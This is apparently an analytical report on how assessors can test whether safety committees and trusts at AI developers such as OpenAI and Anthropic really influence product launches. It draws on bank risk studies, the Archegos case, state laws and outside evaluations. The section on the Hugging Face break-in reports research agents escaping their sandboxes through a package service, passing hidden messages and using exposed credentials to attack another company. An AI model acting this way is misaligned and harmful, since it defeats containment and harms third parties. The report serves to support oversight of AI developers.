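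A committee without technical staff has to rely on the developer's summary of its own tests. The simplest check is to ask for a test that the committee's staff designed or repeated themselves. If there is none, an assessor can ask how many people could have run one, whether they had access to the version that would ship, and how much computing power they received. The assessor also needs to compare what was budgeted with what was delivered. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it, according to a Fortune report cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

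Late test results can leave a committee with the formal power to stop a launch but little practical ability to do so. To check for this, an assessor can compare the dates when the tests finished, when the committee received the results, and when the company committed itself to a launch date, for instance by telling customers. If the commitment came before the results, the committee could still say no, but doing so would be much harder. Short testing periods are a related concern. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its practices remained "really rigorous" and that such descriptions weren't "very fair". Faster tests can still be good, so an assessor should check whether reviewers had time to act on the results.

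If risk staff can reach the board only through the chief executive, directors will hear only the chief executive's side of a dispute with risk staff, or won't hear about it at all. The assessor should ask when the head of risk last met directors without an executive present, and whether the board has ever received a risk paper that the chief executive had not seen first.

### Evidence from American banks

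These checks are worthwhile only if independence and resources are connected to how much risk a company takes. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) looked for such a connection in US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. They considered the alternative that oversight is essentially nominal, with banks appointing risk managers to satisfy supervisors while traders and executives keep the real power.

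Their sample was 72 listed companies from the 100 largest, which together held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they built a risk management index from six facts, mostly taken from public filings:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer, or someone equivalent, covering the whole business
- whether that officer was an executive officer
- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives
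- the officer's pay, excluding shares and options, relative to the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking and finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for the year.

They combined the six components using principal component analysis, a statistical method that sets the weights based on how the components vary together. This meant they did not have to decide for themselves whether pay mattered more than meetings.

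The main outcome was tail risk, which the researchers measured as the average loss on a company's shares over its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. For each increase of one standard deviation in the index, tail risk was 5.4% lower when they compared different companies, and 13.2% lower when they compared each company with itself over time. A 13.2% reduction would lower the mean loss on those days from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Companies with a higher index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

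The figures also show why it isn't enough to check whether a company has a risk officer. Only 40% of the companies had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. The officer's rank still did, since even in 2009 the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of the companies.

Stronger risk controls may not have caused the lower risk. A bank's cautious culture might lead it both to take fewer risks and to hire strong risk managers. Comparing each company with itself over time accounts for cultural differences that stay constant, but not for a change of attitude that leads a bank to cut its risks and strengthen its controls together. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by predicting each company's index from how much other companies of similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000, after Russia's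 financial crisis. The association with lower risk held. However, banks of similar size may also face similar regulators and markets, which could affect their risk directly.

The researchers believe that both explanations matter in practice and are very difficult to separate. One of their results supports the culture explanation, because banks with larger tail losses in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards. The researchers also could not identify which part of the index mattered. When they compared each company with itself, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board committee was significantly associated with tail risk on its own.

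The study is a reason to record rank, pay and committee activity at AI companies, but a high score would not show that a committee had changed any launch. Researchers also could not simply repeat the study on AI companies, because there are few frontier developers and the harm their products do to the public has no daily market price. Some components of the score are becoming easier to collect, though. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and listed companies in the United States must disclose the pay of their five highest-paid executives.

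### OpenAI's committee and the staff behind it

When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included Sam Altman, its chief executive, as well as the chief scientist and the leaders of several safety and security teams, so the committee was partly reviewing its own members' work. That September OpenAI announced that Altman was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, would chair the committee. OpenAI declined to comment when Obsolete asked about Altman's departure.

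This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but Bret Taylor still chairs both the nonprofit's board and the board of the company that the committee oversees. That may help information travel between the two boards, but it also means he would chair both during any disagreement between the committee and the company.

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. His competence is hard to dispute, since he led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also seems willing to disagree with the company. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 15% over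 three years.

His formal position is weaker than some coverage suggested. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, but the foundation itself announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. The announcement said that in that role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This protects the government's judgement of OpenAI and apparently leaves him free to take part in the committee's reviews. To judge his independence on the committee, an assessor would need to know who can remove him and whether he has any financial interest in OpenAI, as a former employee might.

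The OpenAI Foundation argues that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano's appointment improves the committee's expertise, but it is weak evidence that the committee influences product decisions. Christiano wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Much less is known about who sits on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The company's April 2025 framework doesn't name the group's members. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI employee of five years, was its chair and that the leadership rotated every year. Without the other members' names, outsiders can't check whom they report to or what their bonuses depend on.

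These committees also rely on the staff who test the models, and accounts of what happened to those staff conflict. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

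In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. The arrangement may not be entirely new, since a spokesperson said in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams. Constantin argued that no single team now sees all the risks together, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. An assessor could test this by comparing the reports on model capabilities from before and after July 2026, checking who signed them, how many people worked on them, and whether anyone assessed the risks in combination.

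The leaders of this work have also changed often. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the head of Preparedness, in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to become what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed four later departures: Agarwal, head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke, chief futurist Joshua Achiam, and head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, who had been there less than a year.

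These departures may not be protests, since experienced AI researchers have plenty of other offers. OpenAI said that Candela was excited about his new work and had been closely involved in preparing the new framework. An assessor could compare turnover among safety leaders with turnover among product leaders, and check whether launches went ahead while a safety post was empty. A departure is stronger evidence when the person gives a reason. When Jan Leike left the Superalignment team in 2024, for example, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

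Dismissals can affect what the remaining staff are willing to report. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, wrote that OpenAI had fired them from its safety and alignment staff the week before and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they had worked with outside organisations within the company's norms. The letter gives only their side, so it doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. An assessor can still ask the committee whether it sought management's reasons for the dismissals and whether safety staff have brought it fewer concerns since.

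### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tries to secure independence through the choice of directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to apply for a stock market listing, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" and says the company created the trust to help balance its goals responsibly. Trustees are paid but receive no shares, so unlike the founders, they do not get richer from a profitable launch.

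Their technical competence is more debatable. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the five seats were occupied at the time of the filing. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters less if the trustees choose directors who understand AI risk and have technical staff to call on, so an assessor should examine those directors too.

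Electing directors is also a slow way to affect a launch. Trustees who object to an imminent release have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them, before the launch. An assessor should therefore ask what the trustees learn about a model before its release, and from whom.

Separately from the trust, Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds one share carrying 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg puts another block of 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, which implies that the seven together own roughly 10% of Anthropic while controlling just over half of these votes. Anthropic warns buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". This protects the founders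 from investor pressure, whether for faster launches or for more caution.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from a launch, but someone who plans to donate shares still has a reason to want them to be worth more.

The trust's independence from the founders depends on who can change its powers. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Earlier in 2026, the threat came from investors. Fortune (2026) covered a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. An assessor should check the certificate of incorporation for the exact vote now required, and ask who selects new trustees, including the one for the empty seat.

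The reporting line from risk staff to the board also needs checking. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. A risk officer who took a concern past the chief executive to the board would therefore find another executive chairing it. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which lets it opt out of some requirements for independent directors. Its later filings should show whether it does, and its board minutes would show whether the directors elected by the trust ever hear from risk staff without either Amodei present.

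The balance between the trust and the founders could shift over time, because the trust's share has no expiry date, while the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their jointly owned company for 90 days.

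## Getting evidence the company did not select

Most facts that would show whether a governance body has any power, such as the date it received test results, are in records that only the company holds. When the company publishes some of these records, an assessor has to ask which ones it kept back. If its safety committee improved three launches but approved another seventeen without reading the documents, a truthful account of only the three would make the committee seem more influential than it is.

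### Seven sources, ordered by the company's control

A company controls evidence by deciding whether to create it, what to put in it and who may see it. The table starts with the source a company controls most.

| Source | What it can show about a product decision | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Press statements | The date of the decision and the company's stated reason | The company chooses the subject and the timing, and rarely mentions the options it rejected |
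| System cards | Test results and safeguards at launch | Staff finish the card once the launch is settled, so a dispute may appear only as a solved problem |
| Legally required reports | Similar facts, with penalties for false statements | The company still writes the text, and may redact it or disclose only the minimum |
| Securities filings | Who holds power in the company, and which risks could matter to investors | Lawyers write them to limit liability to investors, and list so many risks that a serious one is easy to miss |
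| Outside assessors | Whether the company's account matches its internal evidence | The company usually decides what they see and may redact what they write |
| Employee disclosures | Objections, deadlines and pressure that official accounts omit | One person sees part of the process, and may have a grievance |
| Court records | Internal messages and sworn testimony | They cover only what the parties dispute, often years later, and each side picks its excerpts |

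These sources are ordered from most to least company control, not by accuracy. A system card may report a test result exactly while an employee remembers it wrongly, but the employee is more likely to mention a result the company wanted to leave out. Court records come last because a judge can order a company to hand over messages it would never have published. Litigation has produced evidence about particular launches this way.

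When a company admits something against its own interest, the admission deserves more weight than the company's statements normally do. If it writes in a system card that reviewers wanted another month of testing, it had little reason to invent that. A newspaper story based on a company briefing adds no evidence beyond the briefing itself. An assessor should trace each claim to whoever first made it before concluding that two sources independently support it.

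### What four sets of rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the company has followed its framework. A company that promises committee review of every launch therefore risks a penalty if it falsely says a review took place.

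SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years. A regulator who asks for it within that period can compare it with the published version.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. These requirements will add little evidence about internal governance, although an incident report filed that quickly can help date a later decision to restrict or withdraw a product.

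Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. What those audits can establish about a committee will depend on the auditors' access. AVERI, an organisation led by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, endorsed the bill. Its founding paper, as described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), defined four levels of assurance and argued that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information. An auditor with that access who was checking a promise of committee review would have good reason to ask for the minutes, while one who saw only public documents could confirm only that the promise exists.

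The European Union's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires the most direct evidence of how a company made its decision. Signatories agree to allocate responsibility for managing and overseeing systemic risk, and to give the people responsible adequate resources. For each model, they send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risk. The report must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators informed the decision.

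The public sees much less than regulators do. OpenAI calls its Frontier Governance Framework the "publicly available summary" of a separate Safety & Security Framework, so a fuller text should exist for regulators to read. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of any material change to the public document, which helps an assessor work out which version applied on a launch date.

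None of the four appears to require a company to publish its committee's minutes or report that an executive overrode the committee's advice. A company could truthfully tell the AI Office that its leaders considered the safety group's view, without disclosing that the group had opposed the launch. The European Commission can request further documents, which could include minutes, but it would need a reason to ask. Whistleblower protection may therefore do more than the reporting duties to reveal overrides. SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the authorities about a breach of the Act or a serious danger to the public, and an override could involve either.

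### Embedded assessments at OpenAI

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release, through external interfaces. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should also work inside the company, because many risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

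OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four participants: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
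| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

No assignment covers OpenAI's governance bodies. The assessors may establish whether OpenAI has good evidence about its models, but nobody is assigned to find out how the Safety Advisory Group uses that evidence or what executives do with the group's advice. Charnock and colleagues also recommended starting with technical subjects: the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment.

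Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They will also see safety case documentation, the structured arguments OpenAI prepares for why its work is safe enough to continue. This could help in studying governance, because it may show what evidence decision-makers had.

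OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything further. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

The limits on talking to staff matter most to someone investigating a governance body. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can speak to employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. So an employee who isn't on the list could not privately tell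 Apollo that managers had ignored a warning. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an explanation that Apollo Research may disclose a refusal to confirm and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken about decisions they did not make. But Apollo Research may learn of an override only from conversations with employees, and OpenAI would then have a say in whether the public hears of it.

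Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly, so the committee has a source of information that does not pass through the chief executive. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. If it later allows a launch despite warnings against it in those findings, a dated document will show what information its members had.

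OpenAI can read Transluce's report before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public would therefore be least likely to see evidence that led OpenAI to withhold a model, the strongest kind of product decision, because the model would stay internal and Transluce could not publish the finding.

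Delays before publication can also obscure what happened. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The delay makes sense for a security flaw, but a reader of the final report needs to know when the assessor found the problem, when OpenAI fixed it and whether a launch came in between.

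The assessors' independence varies. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment resembled contract work, and cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Mowshowitz considered the four partners credible but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Charnock and colleagues recommended continuous assessment with detailed reports at least quarterly, which a six-week pilot doesn't provide.

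### METR's correction of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work at Anthropic has already led to a public disagreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but no payment.

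The disagreement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a risk report published in August, the company wrote that AI made the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it added that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". METR used numbers from that version to calculate that research was 1.97 times as fast on one of the company's main measures. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

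Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for faster research progress. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review.

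METR showed that Anthropic had been less sure in private than in public. It did not show that the company's public sentence was false, and it supported the main conclusion about risk. The private doubt still matters to a reviewer deciding whether stricter rules should apply.

Anthropic had said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra noted. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed. The timing is only weak evidence that METR prompted the change, because Anthropic's staff were watching the same figures and a company about to sell shares has its own legal reasons to disclose.

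Readers cannot fully check METR's side of the argument either. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, for the plausible reason that it contained "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what that evidence shows. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026)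 accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and urged Congress to subpoena the company for the full version.

Other reviews have had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR, relying only on Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. A veto is worse for the public than a redaction, because readers can see that a passage has been blacked out but can't see that a review has been suppressed. The published reviews may therefore be a favourable sample.

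Successive drafts can reveal an outsider's effect on a risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, explained the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated review anticipated. Anyone can compare those versions, but an assessor would need the internal drafts of the August report and the comments on them to find out whether one of Anthropic's own governance bodies had questioned the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2".

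### What internal records showed at Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) is an example from banking of what an investigation with access to internal records can find. The bank lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos, the firm that invested Bill Hwang's family fortune, defaulted. Four directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Over three months, its team held more than 80 interviews and collected more than 10 million documents and other data, on which the report is based.

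Credit Suisse had plenty of oversight on paper. The business unit that dealt with Archegos had its own risk staff, including an analyst assigned to the client. An independent credit risk department assigned a second analyst and set limits on the bank's exposure. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists several more groups responsible for such risks, including a Counterparty Oversight Committee. Risk management failed after these controls had found the danger. The investigators wrote that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous".

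Credit Suisse could truthfully have said that it had twice reviewed whether Archegos might damage its reputation. But investigators called the first review, in 2015, largely perfunctory, even though the previous firm of Archegos's founder, Bill Hwang, had pleaded guilty to wire fraud three years earlier. For the second review, in 2018, staff reused some of the compliance documents from the first. Neither review led the bank to set any conditions on doing business with Archegos.

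In 2019, the bank cut the deposit it required on certain Archegos trades from an average of 20% to 7.5%, on the condition that it could demand more if Archegos's holding in any one share grew too large. Holdings regularly passed the agreed limit, but the bank never used this right, apparently for fear of alienating the client. An AI company could similarly approve a launch on the condition that the product team adds a filter if misuse rises, but assign nobody to check whether misuse has risen.

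An organisation chart would also not have shown that, when the head of the business unit's risk team died in February 2020, the bank gave the job to a managing director who had spent several years covering Archegos in sales and marketing.

The Counterparty Oversight Committee (CPOC) discussed Archegos in September 2020, but the bank then failed to reduce its exposure. The committee discussed the client again in March 2021, and Archegos collapsed later that month. The investigators described the bank's response under the heading "Nothing Changes After Archegos is Discussed at CPOC". Minutes of the two meetings could make the committee look effective, because it had identified the right client six months before the default. The investigators had to follow what the bank did after the meetings to see how little the discussions changed.

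The Credit Suisse report has limits as evidence. The bank's own board commissioned it, and hindsight made the warnings easier to recognise. Risk.net's *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that the investigators did not mention the quarterly risk reports that US rules required a governing body to review. Even with millions of documents, the investigation therefore left it unclear who at the top of the bank had been responsible for those reports.

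### Records to request

Few assessors of AI companies will have a loss of that size to justify a full investigation. Regulators may be able to demand records, while auditors and investors should agree on their access in writing before the work begins. Outsiders without that leverage can still ask for evidence and publish the company's answer, as Transluce plans to do.

The assessor should choose the launches. A company asked for an example of good oversight will naturally offer its best one, so it is better to request a list of every launch, delay and cancellation over the past year or two and pick several from it, including some that attracted no attention. The following records are worth requesting for each:

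- The submission to the governance body, with the date it arrived and the full test results behind it. Comparing the two shows whether the product team left anything out.
- Dated drafts of the launch plan, risk report and system card, with reviewers' comments. The earliest plan is the best available guide to what the company would have shipped without the review, although the team may already have adjusted it to avoid an objection.
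- Minutes, including who attended, which options they discussed and who disagreed. Messages from the days before and after the meeting can show whether executives had already made the decision, which tidy minutes may conceal.
- Every condition attached to an approval, with the person responsible, the deadline and the evidence that someone met it. Extensions and waivers belong here too, since Credit Suisse sometimes gave Archegos as long as five months to get back within an agreed limit.
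- Every override, with the name of the person who made it, the reasons, and the date on which the board learned of it. If the company says there were none, the assessor should ask whether anyone had the job of recording them.

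## Reconstructing one launch: GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders who can't get a company's minutes and drafts can still learn a lot from its public statements, because most of them have dates. With process tracing, they can test rival explanations of one decision against dated evidence of how people reached it. GPT-6 Astra suits this method because OpenAI publicly slowed the model down during August 2026, released it on 3 September, and explained itself in several posts along the way.

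### Four tests for an explanation

Suppose a company moves a launch from June to July, and someone claims that its safety committee caused the change. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests for a claim like this:

- A straw-in-the-wind test shifts the odds slightly. If the committee held extra meetings in May, the claim becomes a little more likely, but committees can meet often without changing anything.
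- A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to survive. The committee must have known about the product before the company moved the date. If it first heard of the product in July, the claim is false. If it knew in May, the claim survives, but so may its rivals.
- A smoking-gun test can come close to proving a claim but can't refute it. An email in which the chief executive says the launch must wait for the committee's tests would be strong evidence. Its absence would mean little, since executives often settle such things in conversation.
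- A doubly decisive test can do both. Suppose the company changes launch dates only through a form that states who asked for the change. A form naming the committee confirms the claim, and a form naming the factory refutes it.

Real evidence is rarely this clear. For example, the chief executive might credit the committee out of politeness. The delay and a new filter in the same launch can also have different causes, so it is best to explain each change separately.

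### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of August began with a different model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), many of which had no internet access. Agents that were supposed to work alone discovered that they could use Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

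An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an Artifactory outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks, and some of its tasks may have no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found working credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Over the next two days agents used the credentials and several previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion.

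OpenAI admitted that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company had not been running monitors on these tests. These admissions are somewhat credible because they are against OpenAI's interest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

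OpenAI says Astra played no part in the incident. But the incident gave the company a strong reason to slow down in August, whatever its governance bodies thought, and anyone who claims that those bodies delayed Astra has to take this into account.

Outside investigators can't help much with that question. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis of the incident on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That week includes the break-in but not the May warnings or any of the August decisions about Astra.

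### Who decided at each step

Astra became public news on Friday 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

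OpenAI had started slowing down before that conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that a member of OpenAI's technical staff had said at the Black Hat security conference earlier the same week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

The table gives the main steps up to the release, with the people or bodies OpenAI named as making each decision.

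| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 19–21 July | Began stopping ExploitGym runs and disclosed its part in the incident | Not named |
| Week of 3 August | Told a security conference that it was slowing research | Not named |
| 6–7 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Not named |
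| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, including some for Astra | Not named in later accounts |
| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run | Not named |
| 1 September | Published its finding that Astra was Critical, and called the safeguards sufficient for release | Not named |
| 3 September | Released Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations | The Safety Advisory Group recommended, and "OpenAI leadership" decided |

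For most of these steps, OpenAI wrote only that "we" had concluded, paused or restarted something. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, presented the Critical finding to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). She spoke for the company, but she may not have made the finding herself.

The restart on 28 August is especially unclear. Two days earlier, OpenAI wrote that it was introducing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart. The old rules were apparently not clear enough, and outsiders can't tell whether the new ones were ready when someone approved the restart.

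OpenAI does name a risk governance body for the release itself, the Safety Advisory Group. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an internal Safeguards Report informed the group's recommendation and the determination by OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or his delegate) that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

So the claim that the group influenced the launch passes a hoop test, because the group reviewed Astra's safeguards before the public release. But the statement doesn't include the date of the recommendation, any conditions on it, or whether the group had rejected an earlier set of safeguards. OpenAI's description would fit a group that demanded three weeks of extra work as well as one that signed a finished report.

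The role of the board's Safety and Security Committee is harder to establish. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its posts about Astra on 7 August, 1 September and 3 September. The OpenAI Foundation described the committee's role that month but did not say whether it had reviewed Astra. That omission is weak evidence at most, because the committee keeps its proceedings confidential. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether it had ever had to halt or change a release. OpenAI's posts would probably look the same whether the committee had questioned Astra's safeguards for a week or had never discussed them.

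### What changed before the release

OpenAI delayed Astra, but nobody outside the company knows by how much because OpenAI had not announced a launch date. The release came just under four weeks after the warning on 7 August.

The training pause is a poor measure of the delay because it partly concerned other models. OpenAI said on 1 September that it had paused certain training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back some larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer. The run that restarted on 28 August appears to have been one of these larger runs. If so, the restart shows when OpenAI trusted its new training environment and had little to do with whether the Astra that customers received six days later was ready.

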